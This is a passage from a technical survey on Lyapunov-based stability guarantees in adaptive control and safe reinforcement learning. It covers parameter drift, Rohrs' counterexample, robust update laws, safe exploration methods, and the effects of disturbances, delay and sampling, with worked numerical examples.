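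The danger appears when the plant has dynamics that the model omits. Suppose the input passes through two small lags in a row, each with a time constant of 0.1. With fixed gains, this loop is stable only while a < 6.8. If a starts at 2.24, drift takes it past that limit after about 100 units of time. The oscillations that follow make x² larger, which raises θ̂ even faster. With d = 0.1 the same failure takes about 10,000 units, because the time to failure is proportional to 1/d². A short trial would miss it. (A delay in the loop limits the gain in a similar way.)

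### Remedies and their costs

A *dead zone* stops learning while the error is below a threshold. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) adds a dead zone and limits on each parameter to an adaptive controller. In the drift example with a threshold of 0.2, θ̂ stops at 7. The controller never corrects an error smaller than 0.2. The engineer also has to know how large d can be, because if d were 2, the drift would continue to a = 10, past the stability limit.

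*Projection* keeps the estimate θ̂ inside a set chosen in advance. When the learning rule would push θ̂ outside the set, projection removes the outward part of the motion. If the set is convex and contains the true θ, this can only reduce the parameter error, so the Lyapunov proof still holds. The engineer has to know such a set. For example, if θ̂ is capped at 5 and k = 1, the controller cannot stabilise a plant whose θ is above 6.

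*Leakage*, also called σ-modification, pulls the estimate back towards zero: dθ̂/dt = γ(x² − σθ̂). It requires no bound on θ or d, but it gives up exact convergence even without a disturbance. In the example, leakage lowers θ̂ until the controller is too weak to hold x at zero, and x then settles at √(σ(θ − k)), or 0.14 for σ = 0.01. The size of this error depends on the unknown θ, but Karafyllis and Krstic insist that one must know how large the final neighbourhood is. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such modifications to regularisation in machine learning, where a penalty keeps weights small.

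A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error. The survey *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) explains that the leak then fades as tracking improves, so the weights can still reach their ideal values if there is persistent excitation and no approximation error. Without excitation, the fading does not always help. With dθ̂/dt = γ(x² − μ|x|θ̂), the example loop has resting points at zero but also a stable one at |x| = μ(θ − k).

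The table compares the resting values for θ = 3, k = 1 and γ = 1, starting from x = 1 and θ̂ = 0, and leaves out the extra lags.

| Rule | x with d = 0 | x with d = 1 | θ̂ with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | Tends to 0 | Grows without limit |
| Dead zone, threshold 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Projection, θ̂ ≤ 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 6.1 |

### Rohrs' counterexample

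By the end of the 1970s several groups had proved global stability for adaptive controllers under ideal assumptions. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how little it took to break these controllers. Their designer believes that the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u. In fact the input first passes through a fast, well-damped lag,

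d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u,

and v drives the plant in place of u. The controller u = k_y y + k_r r adjusts both gains to make y follow the reference model dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. Without the lag, the right gains are k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. With the lag, a controller with fixed gains stays stable as long as k_y is above about −17, which looks like a generous margin. The simulations started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

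| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, but k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | Output settles with an error, but k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |

Both kinds of failure come from the learning rule, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a constant part, whose integral grows without limit. At 16.1 radians per unit of time, the plant and its lag shift a sine wave by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforces the oscillation it should oppose. At other frequencies the gains drift, as in the previous example. Rohrs and colleagues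 found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, the same 1/d² dependence as before.

In a 1983 report with the same title, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. But in the 1985 version, they accepted these algorithms where a backup controller known to be stable, or another safeguard, could take over.

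### The replies

Karl Johan Åström's commentary, printed directly after the 1985 paper, blames the lack of excitation. A constant command can determine only one parameter, and this controller adjusts two. The gains in the simulations support this explanation. When r is constant, y settles at exactly r whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. The correct gains, k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5, satisfy this equation, but so do k_y = −17 and k_r = 17.5, which are at the edge of instability. A disturbance can push the gains along this line with almost no visible effect on y. Åström recommends using a command with enough low-frequency motion, or else adding a probing signal or switching adaptation off when the data are poor.

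Rohrs and colleagues accept that excitation helps but say it does not always prevent instability. The command at 16.1 rad/s is exciting by the usual measure, yet it destabilises the loop. The excitation has to be at frequencies where the model is accurate, and strong enough there to outweigh excitation at other frequencies. Even then, the loop may tolerate only an extremely small model error.

Another reply does not require excitation. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for any bounded command, for a class of lags that includes Rohrs' example. The paper limits the magnitude of the feedback gain to 16.7. In a simulation with a command of 16.1, the signals stay bounded with projection and become unstable without it.

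The theorem is valid, but its guarantee is weaker than it seems. The limit of 16.7 is just inside the stability limit of about 17.03, and calculating that limit requires the parameters of the supposedly unmodelled lag. Hussain and colleagues also fix k_r at 1.5 and adapt only the feedback gain, so their controller is simpler than Rohrs'. The theorem does not guarantee accurate tracking either, and with a constant command of 10 their loop settles into a permanent cycle. With the constants they report, their formula for the bound on the state gives more than 20 million times the largest command. The simulated signals are far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

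In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues extend the projection approach to linear plants with more state variables, provided the controller can measure all of them.

*Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) traces part of the fragility of discrete-time controllers to a small numerical change in the classical estimator, known as the projection algorithm. The estimator divides by the size of the measured signals, and engineers had changed it to avoid dividing by zero. The original version gives exponential stability and a bounded response to noise, and it tolerates some unmodelled dynamics.

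### Update laws for deep networks

The cancellation in the network proof works because the output is linear in the weights. In a deep network only the last layer has this property. Lyapunov-derived laws for all layers therefore use the network's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to every weight. Near the current weights,

network(w*) − network(ŵ) = J(w* − ŵ) + remainder,

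and the rule dŵ/dt = γJᵀx cancels the first term. The remainder joins ε in dV/dt, and for smooth networks it can grow with the square of the weight error. The ultimate bound therefore depends on how far the weights can stray, so projection (or something like it) becomes part of the proof instead of an optional safeguard.

Deep networks also make the "ideal weight vector" ambiguous. In *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network with output w₁w₀x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₀ leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many weight pairs are equally good. Any of them can be used in a tracking proof. To make identification meaningful, they define the ideal weights as those that minimise the approximation error plus a penalty σ|w|² over a bounded set that contains zero,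 and note that a large enough σ makes this problem convex.

In Hart and colleagues' own example, strict convexity is too strong a requirement. The gradient of the penalised error is zero at w₁ = w₀ = 0, so if the problem is strictly convex, zero is its only minimum and the "ideal" network outputs zero. A smaller σ avoids this but leaves two separate minima with opposite signs. They also consider this weaker case, in which the ideal weights are unique only within some neighbourhood.

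Their main contribution is a learning rule that reuses stored data, an approach called *concurrent learning*. The first example shows why it helps. Suppose the controller has recorded states xⱼ together with the values yⱼ = dx/dt − u at those moments, which equal θxⱼ when there is no disturbance. Change the rule to

dθ̂/dt = γ[x² + κ Σ xⱼ(yⱼ − θ̂xⱼ)], with κ > 0.

Then dV/dt = −kx² − κ(Σxⱼ²)(θ̂ − θ)², which is negative definite if at least one record has xⱼ ≠ 0. θ̂ then converges to θ, so the plant has to move only for a while. The stored data also stop the drift, because they pull θ̂ towards a value that fits them, whereas leakage pulls it towards zero. But a disturbance during recording leaves an error in the estimate.

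This is harder for a deep network because J changes with the weights. Hart and colleagues recompute the stored terms with newer weights. They also have to estimate dx/dt, so they use an estimator with a known settling time and record data only after it has settled. They guarantee that the weights converge to a neighbourhood of the ideal weights.

In simulations, the new rule approximated the unknown dynamics 40.5% to 73.6% better than the baseline, with similar tracking error and control effort. On data away from the trajectory, the improvements were 58.88% and 74.75%. Similar tracking despite such different model accuracy is consistent with the classic proof, in which x converges whether or not θ̂ is correct.

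Other recent work changes which weights are updated, or how. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* selects a single layer to update after an actuator fault and proves an ultimate bound on the tracking error. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random motion to the weights for exploration and reduces it as the tracking error and weight estimates indicate progress. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends the approach to transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

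The guarantees weaken again for plants with random disturbances. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* proves exponential convergence to an ultimate bound, but only in a probabilistic sense. The assumed limit on the network's approximation error holds only inside a bounded region, and unbounded noise can eventually push the state out of any such region.

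## Reinforcement learning under a Lyapunov constraint

A reinforcement learner changes its policy according to the rewards it receives, whereas an adaptive controller updates its weights by a rule derived from a Lyapunov proof. To improve, the learner must sometimes try actions whose effects it can't predict. A bad trial in simulation harms no one, but an insulin dose can't be removed once a pump has delivered it. A guarantee therefore has to cover the actions tried during learning as well as the final policy.

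Researchers use Lyapunov functions to constrain reinforcement learning in three ways, which provide different guarantees. A certified region of attraction can confine exploration so that the system can return to the target after every trial. A Lyapunov function for accumulated cost can keep the average harm below a limit. Training can also penalise policies under which V fails to fall, but this provides no guarantee until someone verifies the trained policy.

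### Choosing only among safe actions

The idea goes back to *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002). The learner switches between control laws that the designer has chosen in advance so that each one lowers a function L by at least Δ every time the learner uses it. From a state s, the system then reaches the goal within L(s)/Δ choices (rounded up). The proof assumes nothing about the learning algorithm, so this bound holds even if the learner chooses at random.

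One task is to swing up a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. L is the energy the pendulum must gain to match its energy when upright at rest. Both control laws add energy by pushing in the direction of motion, with different strengths and a correction near states where the torque would balance gravity. Once L reaches zero, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top. This learner reached the goal every time over 25 simulated runs of 20,000 learning trials each. But the designer needed to know the pendulum's dynamics to construct L and the control laws.

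### A certified region that grows with data

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the learner discover part of the dynamics, which they model with a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts the next state μ with uncertainty σ for every state and input, and the uncertainty grows with distance from past measurements. The central assumption is that the model is *well calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within βσ of μ for all states, inputs and stages of learning at once.

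If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, then V at the next state is at most V(μ) + L_V βσ. The method checks this bound on a grid and requires

V(μ) + L_V βσ < V(x) − Lτ

at every grid point x in the sublevel set. Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the change in V can vary between states. L grows with the steepness of the policy, so a policy that reacts sharply needs a finer grid.

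The running example shows the arithmetic in continuous time. If the grid points are 0.1 apart, every state is within 0.05 of one. A Lipschitz constant of 2 is valid for |x| ≤ 1, so the margin is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. At x = 0.5, V falls at a rate of 0.1875, which exceeds the margin, so this point certifies all states from 0.45 to 0.55. At x = 0.2, V falls at only 0.0384, so the point fails, although the loop is stable there. The points at 0.1 and 0.3 also fail, while those from 0.4 to 0.9 pass. As in the earlier checks, no grid can certify states all the way to the target, so Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that already stabilises a small set around it, which in this example has to cover |x| ≤ 0.35.

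If the model's prediction of dx/dt can be wrong by up to e, the upper bound on dV/dt rises by |x|e. The point 0.4 then passes only if e < 0.086, 0.5 only if e < 0.175, and 0.9 only if e < 0.060. If e is 0.15 everywhere outside the initial set, the points from 0.5 to 0.8 pass, but the certified region cannot extend to them because it would have to include 0.4, which fails. Measurements near 0.35 reduce e at 0.4. Once e drops below 0.086 there, the region expands to |x| ≤ 0.85.

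The practical algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Improve the policy on the current model, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition.
2. Find the largest sublevel set V ≤ c in which every grid point passes.
3. List the state–input pairs in that set whose next state has V ≤ c even in the worst case.
4. Use the current policy to drive the system to the pair about which the model is least certain, and apply that input.
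5. Add the measurement to the model.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, which falls if it leans too far. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers, so the method does not require a simple controller, but the pendulum had only two state variables.

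The grid makes larger plants difficult to handle, as it did for the verification methods in an earlier section. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the need for a known safe initial policy as another drawback. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the 2017 method relies on manual resets at every time step. The 2017 algorithm itself drives the system to each test state, but its exploration theorem assumes that every state in the certified region is reachable, which is often false without a reset.

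Later work replaced the grid with planning. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues compute confidence regions for whole predicted trajectories and require each plan to end in a safe set, which can be a certified sublevel set. They tested the method on a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), exploration plans must end in the safe set under every plausible model, and exploration stops when no reachable state is uncertain enough to be worth measuring.

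### Limiting the expected cost

A different approach gives up on convergence and limits harm. A *constrained Markov decision process* has a reward to maximise and a separate cost d(x) for entering undesirable states, whose expected total must stay below a limit d₀. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce this with a non-negative function L that is zero once the task ends and satisfies

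L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(next state)], with L(x₀) ≤ d₀ at the starting state x₀.

At each step, L must fall, on average, by at least the cost just incurred. Summing these inequalities along a trajectory shows that the expected total cost is at most L(x₀), and hence at most d₀. The learner can therefore enforce the limit on total cost by imposing a separate condition at each state whenever it updates the policy.

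L is built from a baseline policy that already meets the limit, with the policy's unused allowance spread over the trip. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline's average cost is 2, and the average trip takes 60 steps. The allowance is then (5 − 2)/60 = 0.05 per step, and L is the baseline's expected future cost plus 0.05 for each expected remaining step. A new policy is acceptable if it satisfies the inequality for this L, and it then becomes the baseline for the next update.

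The experiments used a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles, where each step on an obstacle costs 1 and 5% of moves go in a random direction. With a known model, the Lyapunov version of policy iteration met the cost limit and performed well at every obstacle density. Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted cost from the reward, came close to the best reward but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. When the model was unknown, the Lyapunov methods stayed within the limit once they had found a safe policy, but they started from random policies, so the guarantee did not cover the period before that. The neural-network versions keep the guarantee only if their estimates of future cost are accurate.

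The guarantee applies to the average cost per trip. In this task, a trip lasts at most 200 steps. A policy that avoids every obstacle on 39 trips but spends all 200 steps of the fortieth on obstacles has an average cost of 5, so it meets the limit. If the cost counted low glucose readings, a policy could meet its limit and still cause a long, severe episode of hypoglycaemia in one patient.

### Newer methods for expected cost

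Two 2026 methods from ETH Zurich extend the work on learned dynamics, but they bound expected cost instead of proving stability. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, needs a conservative fallback policy that keeps expected cost within the limit under every plausible model. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over. For example, if the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 3, the learner can continue with an estimate of 1.5 but not with 2.5. The estimate serves much the same purpose as Chow and colleagues' L. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods on two simulated benchmark suites, and they also ran it on hardware.

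In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw many possible models from the Gaussian process and accept a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit under each of them. On simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, their method met the limit at every iteration in five runs per task. They also drove a remote-controlled race car around an obstacle, using an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process and limiting the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car stayed safe in all three runs.

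The main text plots violations without reporting counts, and the number of runs is small. If three independent runs all finish without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% per run, at 95% confidence. "Safe" also means that the expected cost stayed below the limit, which rules out collisions only if the limit is zero.

The theorem behind the method needs far more sampled models than anyone would use. The required number is

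M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of state variables, B limits the complexity of the unknown dynamics, and φ grows as the sampled model has to match the truth more closely. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, two state variables need about 66,000 models and four need about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and say that far fewer work in practice. Their experiments therefore support the method, but the theorem does not cover a version that uses fewer samples.

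### When the confidence bounds are wrong

All these model-based guarantees depend on calibration. Suppose the plant in the running example is dx/dt = 1.5x³ + u, but the model predicts x³ + u. Inside |x| ≤ 0.35 the two differ by at most 0.021, which measurement noise can easily hide. At x = 0.9 they differ by 0.36. If the model's reported uncertainty at that point is still below 0.060, and the other points pass, the method certifies |x| ≤ 0.95. The true region of attraction ends at |x| = 0.816, so a state that starts at 0.9 diverges. The assumed Lipschitz constant of 2 is also too low, because the true slope of dV/dt at 0.95 is 3.2.

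Expanding the region slowly gives some warning. At 0.6 the prediction is already off by 0.11, so a learner that compares predictions with measurements could stop there. However, some of the theory can undermine this check. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both intersect each new confidence interval with all earlier ones. This tightens the intervals if they are correct, but if an early interval missed the true value, every later one will miss it too, because new measurements can never widen the intersection.

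To compute the theoretical β, the engineer must supply a bound on the complexity of the unknown dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the resulting intervals too conservative and fixed β at 2 in their experiment. They note that the condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, rather than for all states at once. If the errors at 100 grid points were independent and normally distributed, there would be a 99% chance that at least one exceeded two standard deviations. Errors at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so the real chance is lower, but β = 2 no longer gives a probability for the whole region.

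In Vignola and colleagues' experiments, a learner that ignored uncertainty and enforced the limit only on the average model violated that limit in both simulated tasks. On the race car, the corresponding version had higher collision costs during training.

### Penalising a rise in V

Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates future reward or cost. The Lyapunov versions also train a network for V, or use the critic as V, and change the actor's loss to favour actions that lower V. They usually need no model of the plant, which makes them easy to apply to large systems. *MSACL* (2025) defines a "stability advantage" that is positive when a recorded stretch of trajectory meets an exponential decay condition, and trains the policy to make such behaviour more likely. *LC-SAC* (2026) adds the Lyapunov condition to the loss of the standard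 soft actor-critic algorithm.

The policy that generates the data keeps changing during training, so a Lyapunov function V learned only from the current policy's trials makes no use of earlier ones. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, reuse the older data and report that two standard algorithms then perform better on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor.

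The average penalty can be low even when the closed loop is unsafe. In the running example, if starting states are drawn uniformly from |x| ≤ 1.1, dV/dt averages −0.11, so V falls on average. Yet 9% of these states lie beyond |x| = 1 and escape to infinity. They add only 0.011 to the average penalty, so training may leave them unsafe in exchange for more reward elsewhere. Concentrating training on states the policy already visits makes the problem worse, because rare states then hardly affect the loss. The trained V therefore still needs the formal checks described earlier.

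Using the critic as V is also difficult because most critics discount future cost by a factor γ per step, and a discounted cost can be finite even when the state diverges. For example, if the state x grows by 5% per step, the cost per step is x², and γ = 0.9, the exact discounted cost is about 129x². This function is smooth, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, but it rises along every trajectory that starts away from the target. The exact discounted cost falls only where the current cost exceeds 1 − γ times the discounted cost, so the decrease condition still needs checking. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) develops CALF, an approach designed to use the critic as V without a fallback policy.

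*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) aims for a guarantee from a finite number of samples. It shows that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, is a special case of its Lyapunov method with the cost used as V. This helps explain why ordinary reinforcement learning often finds stabilising policies, although REINFORCE by itself gives no conditions that guarantee success.

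### What caution costs

In pendulum experiments, Perkins and Barto directly measured the drawbacks of a Lyapunov constraint. They compared four learners with progressively less built-in knowledge and stopped any trial that reached 900 seconds.

| Control laws available | First ten tests that reached the goal | Average time in first ten tests | Average time in last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-adding laws only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
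| Energy-adding laws and constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torques only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and a balancing law | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The constrained learner was far better at the start but about 12% slower than the least constrained one at the end. It could push only in the direction of motion, which adds little energy near the top of a swing, where the pendulum barely moves. The other learners could push against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner, which loses a little energy but gains more on the next swing. The least constrained learner could also keep using the motor after the pendulum had enough energy to coast to the top.

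The more recent methods have other drawbacks. SOOPER's theorem adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the estimated cost. With four state variables, a discount of 0.99, noise of 0.1, β = 2 and costs of at most 1 per step, an uncertainty of only 0.001 adds about 6 units of cost per step. That would immediately exceed the limit of 5 in the earlier example, so the fallback policy would almost always be in control. Vignola and colleagues criticise such penalties as too conservative. Their own theorem guarantees near-optimal reward only among policies that the learner can reach from its initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe policies, so the learner may never find a better policy if unsafe ones separate it from those it can reach.

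Part of the performance loss comes from fixing V in advance. The time remaining until the goal is a Lyapunov function for the fastest pendulum policy, but nobody can compute it before finding that policy. Chow and colleagues partly avoid this by recomputing their Lyapunov function L from the latest policy at every update.

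## What disturbances, model error, delay and sampling do to the guarantee

Every certificate so far is a proof about an equation, and a real plant never follows its equation exactly. Meals or gusts of wind disturb the state, actuators reach their limits, and commands arrive late. Lyapunov's argument often still holds in a weaker form, with a smaller starting region and an ultimate bound instead of convergence. For small systems, we can calculate how much weaker the guarantee is.

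### Input-to-state stability

Let d(t) be a disturbance acting on the closed loop, so that dx/dt = f(x, d). The loop is *input-to-state stable* if every trajectory satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |d|),

where sup |d| is the largest size the disturbance reaches. The term β grows with the starting distance and fades to zero over time. The function γ is increasing, with γ(0) = 0, and gives the ultimate bound. Without a disturbance, the definition reduces to global asymptotic stability. *The role of convexity on saddle-point dynamics* (2016) describes the property as a graceful degradation of convergence as the disturbance grows.

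A Lyapunov function proves it if

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

where α and σ are zero at zero and increase without limit. V then falls whenever the state is far enough from the target relative to the disturbance, a reading that *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems* (2019) spells out. For systems that move in steps, the change in V replaces dV/dt, as in *Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020).

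The definition must hold for every starting state and every bounded disturbance, which most controllers cannot achieve. The running example fails it because trajectories that start beyond |x| = 1 escape even without a disturbance. *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional control systems* (2012) defines a local version that adds a limit on the state and a limit on the disturbance, both of which a safety claim has to state.

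The shape of V also affects the ultimate bound. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) requires V to decrease when the state is outside a ball of radius μ. The state can enter this ball and leave again, so the ultimate bound comes from a sublevel set that contains the whole ball. If the certified region is too small compared with the ball, the paper's theorem guarantees only that the state stays in the region.

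Take the glucose loop with a varying push, y″ + 0.4y′ + y = d, where |d| ≤ 10. For the earlier function V = 2.7y² + yy′ + 2.5(y′)²,

dV/dt = −(y² + (y′)²) + (y + 5y′)d,

so V falls outside a ball of radius 51. The smallest sublevel set containing that ball lets glucose drop 56 mg/dL below the target, to 54. The real loop does better. A steady push of 10 moves glucose by about 15 mg/dL at first, before it settles 10 away from the target. The worst possible push, which reverses in time with the loop's own swings, moves it by 32. From a steady start at 110, glucose therefore stays above 70, but this V cannot prove it. A test with steady pushes alone would miss about half of the worst deviation.

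### Damaging the running example

The plant dx/dt = x³ + u with u = −x and V = x²/2 has a certified region of |x| < 1. With a disturbance of size at most D,

dV/dt ≤ −|x|(|x| − |x|³ − D),

so V falls wherever |x| − |x|³ exceeds D. Solving for the two states at which they are equal gives these approximate figures.

| Largest disturbance D | Certified starts, \|x\| below | Ultimate bound on \|x\| |
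|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The region and the bound meet at |x| = 0.577, where |x| − |x|³ peaks at 0.385. The guarantee weakens gradually as the disturbance grows to 0.385, and above that this V gives no guarantee. No other V could do better, because a constant push of 0.4, for example, carries the state from the target to infinity in about 18 units of time.

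If there is no disturbance but the true cubic coefficient is 1.5 instead of 1, the region of convergence shrinks to |x| < 0.82, as in the earlier example of a wrong model. A certified start at 0.9 then diverges. Starts inside 0.82 still converge all the way to the target, because the model error, 0.5x³, is zero at the target.

*Constrained Koopman Control Parametrization* (2026) treats this kind of error more generally. Koopman methods replace the state with a longer list of functions of the state, chosen so that the dynamics become nearly linear. If the remaining error is at most a fixed fraction of the list's norm, a matrix inequality can confirm that a quadratic V still falls. In the running example, the state still converges to the target from |x| < 0.89 under an unknown error of up to 0.2|x|. If the error can be as large as 0.2 and does not shrink near the target, the guarantee is only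 that the state eventually stays within the ultimate bound of 0.21. It therefore helps to know how the error behaves near the target, as well as how large it gets.

Tightening the earlier actuator limit from 0.5 to 0.3 shrinks the region from |x| < 0.79 to |x| < 0.67.

The three faults together shrink the certified region more than any one does alone. For x > 0.3, the state can move outward at up to 1.5x³ − 0.3 + 0.2, which is positive once x exceeds 0.405. States that start within 0.40 end within about 0.22. Analyzing each fault separately gives regions of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.67, all far too large when the faults occur together. If the disturbance could reach 0.3, it could cancel the actuator's full output and leave no region to certify.

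Engineers can build the actuator limits into the controller before verifying it. Hu and colleagues pass the network's output through tanh and scale it by the smaller of the upward and downward limits, so that no command exceeds either. For an insulin pump that delivers 1 unit an hour in the background and at most 10, this design would restrict the controller to raising or cutting delivery by 1 unit an hour, although the pump could raise it by 9. Wei and colleagues clip the output at each limit separately, which keeps the full range.

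### Delayed and held commands

Delay breaks the formula for dV/dt itself. Consider the loop

dx/dt = −Kx(t − τ),

in which the controller responds to the state as it was a time τ ago. With V = x²/2, dV/dt = −Kx(t)x(t − τ), which is positive whenever x has recently changed sign. The state of a delayed loop is its whole recent history, so a Lyapunov function for it has to depend on that history too.

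For this linear loop, there is a shortcut. Solutions are built from terms e^(λt) with λ = −Ke^(−λτ). The loop loses stability when some λ reaches the imaginary axis, λ = iω. Separating real and imaginary parts gives cos ωτ = 0 and ω = K sin ωτ. This first happens at ωτ = π/2 with ω = K, so the loop is stable only if

Kτ < π/2.

If insulin took 15 minutes to act and then acted all at once, K could be at most about 0.105 per minute. At the limit, glucose would oscillate with a period of four delays, or one hour.

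Sampling also limits how large the gain K can be. If dx/dt = u and the controller reads x every h minutes, holding u = −Kx until the next reading, the state goes from x to (1 − Kh)x over one interval. It shrinks only if |1 − Kh| < 1, so Kh must lie between 0 and 2. With readings every five minutes, K must be below 0.4 per minute.

Delay and sampling together limit the gain K more than either does alone. With five-minute readings and a 15-minute delay, the state follows x(k+1) = x(k) − Khx(k−3), which is stable for Kh below 2 cos(3π/7) = 0.445, or K below 0.089 per minute. Holding the command between readings acts roughly like an extra delay of half a sampling interval.

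These limits describe linear loops, so for a nonlinear plant they hold only near the target. There, the running example behaves like dx/dt = −x(t − τ) and tolerates delays up to 1.57. But a delay of 0.12, less than a tenth of that limit, can break the certificate if the plant starts at x = 0.9 and no command reaches it until the delay has passed. The cubic term carries x just past 1 in that time. The commands that follow are based on earlier, smaller values of x, so they are too weak to stop the state from escaping.

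### Verifying against every permitted disturbance

The tutorial by Li and colleagues extends the verification of discrete-time systems to disturbances. The next state is now g(x, w), where w is the disturbance. A function ψ(w) measures its size, and v is the largest value that ψ may take. For some κ between 0 and 1, the verifier must show that every x in the box with V(x) ≤ ρ, and every permitted w, satisfy

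V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), with g(x, w) still in the box.

If v/κ ≤ ρ, a trajectory that starts in the part of the box where V ≤ ρ stays there. The next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which is at most ρ because v ≤ κρ.

For example, let x⁺ = 0.9x + w with |w| ≤ 0.05, where x⁺ is the next state. Take V = |x| and ψ(w) = |w|. Then V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + |w|, so κ = 0.1, v = 0.05 and v/κ = 0.5. If the state starts within 0.5 of zero, it stays there, and if it starts farther away, it decays towards that range. No smaller bound is possible, because a constant w of 0.05 holds the state at 0.5.

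The bound depends on the choice of ψ and κ. With V = x², the values κ = 0.1 and ψ = 10w² again give a bound of 0.5. With κ = 0.05, the best multiple of w² is about 6.8, and the bound loosens to 0.58. In a trained system nobody knows the best values in advance, so a loose bound may reflect these choices rather than a poor controller.

Each disturbance adds a dimension to the verifier's search. Wei and colleagues avoid this when the disturbance enters the dynamics as an added term Gd with |d| ≤ ε(x). The worst disturbance then points along the gradient of V, and the condition becomes

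∇V · f + |∇V G| ε(x) ≤ −ω(x) for |x| ≥ μ,

with ω positive definite. It contains only x. To tighten the verifier's bounds, they use networks whose slopes have a fixed limit and derive limits on the second and third derivatives. They tested the method in simulation on six systems, including a cart-pole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) handle model errors that have no fixed formula. They allow any unmodelled effect that satisfies a quadratic inequality, such as a limit on its output relative to its input. They train the controller and a Lyapunov-like function against the worst states and effects found so far, then verify the result with α,β-CROWN. Their baseline uses linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), constraints for a semidefinite program, and replaces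 the known nonlinearities with quadratic bounds as well.

In two numerical examples, they certified regions up to 78 times larger than the baseline did. But the baseline is conservative, because quadratic bounds on a known nonlinearity also allow behaviour that the plant never shows, so the comparison does not measure how much of the true region remains under the uncertainty.

A guarantee called "robust" can also cover only some sources of error. The robust condition that Hu and colleagues certify allows for noise in the data used to fit the model, but it assumes that once the controller is running, no disturbance acts on the plant and the measurements are exact. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a gust of wind during use.

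### Where the model-error bound comes from

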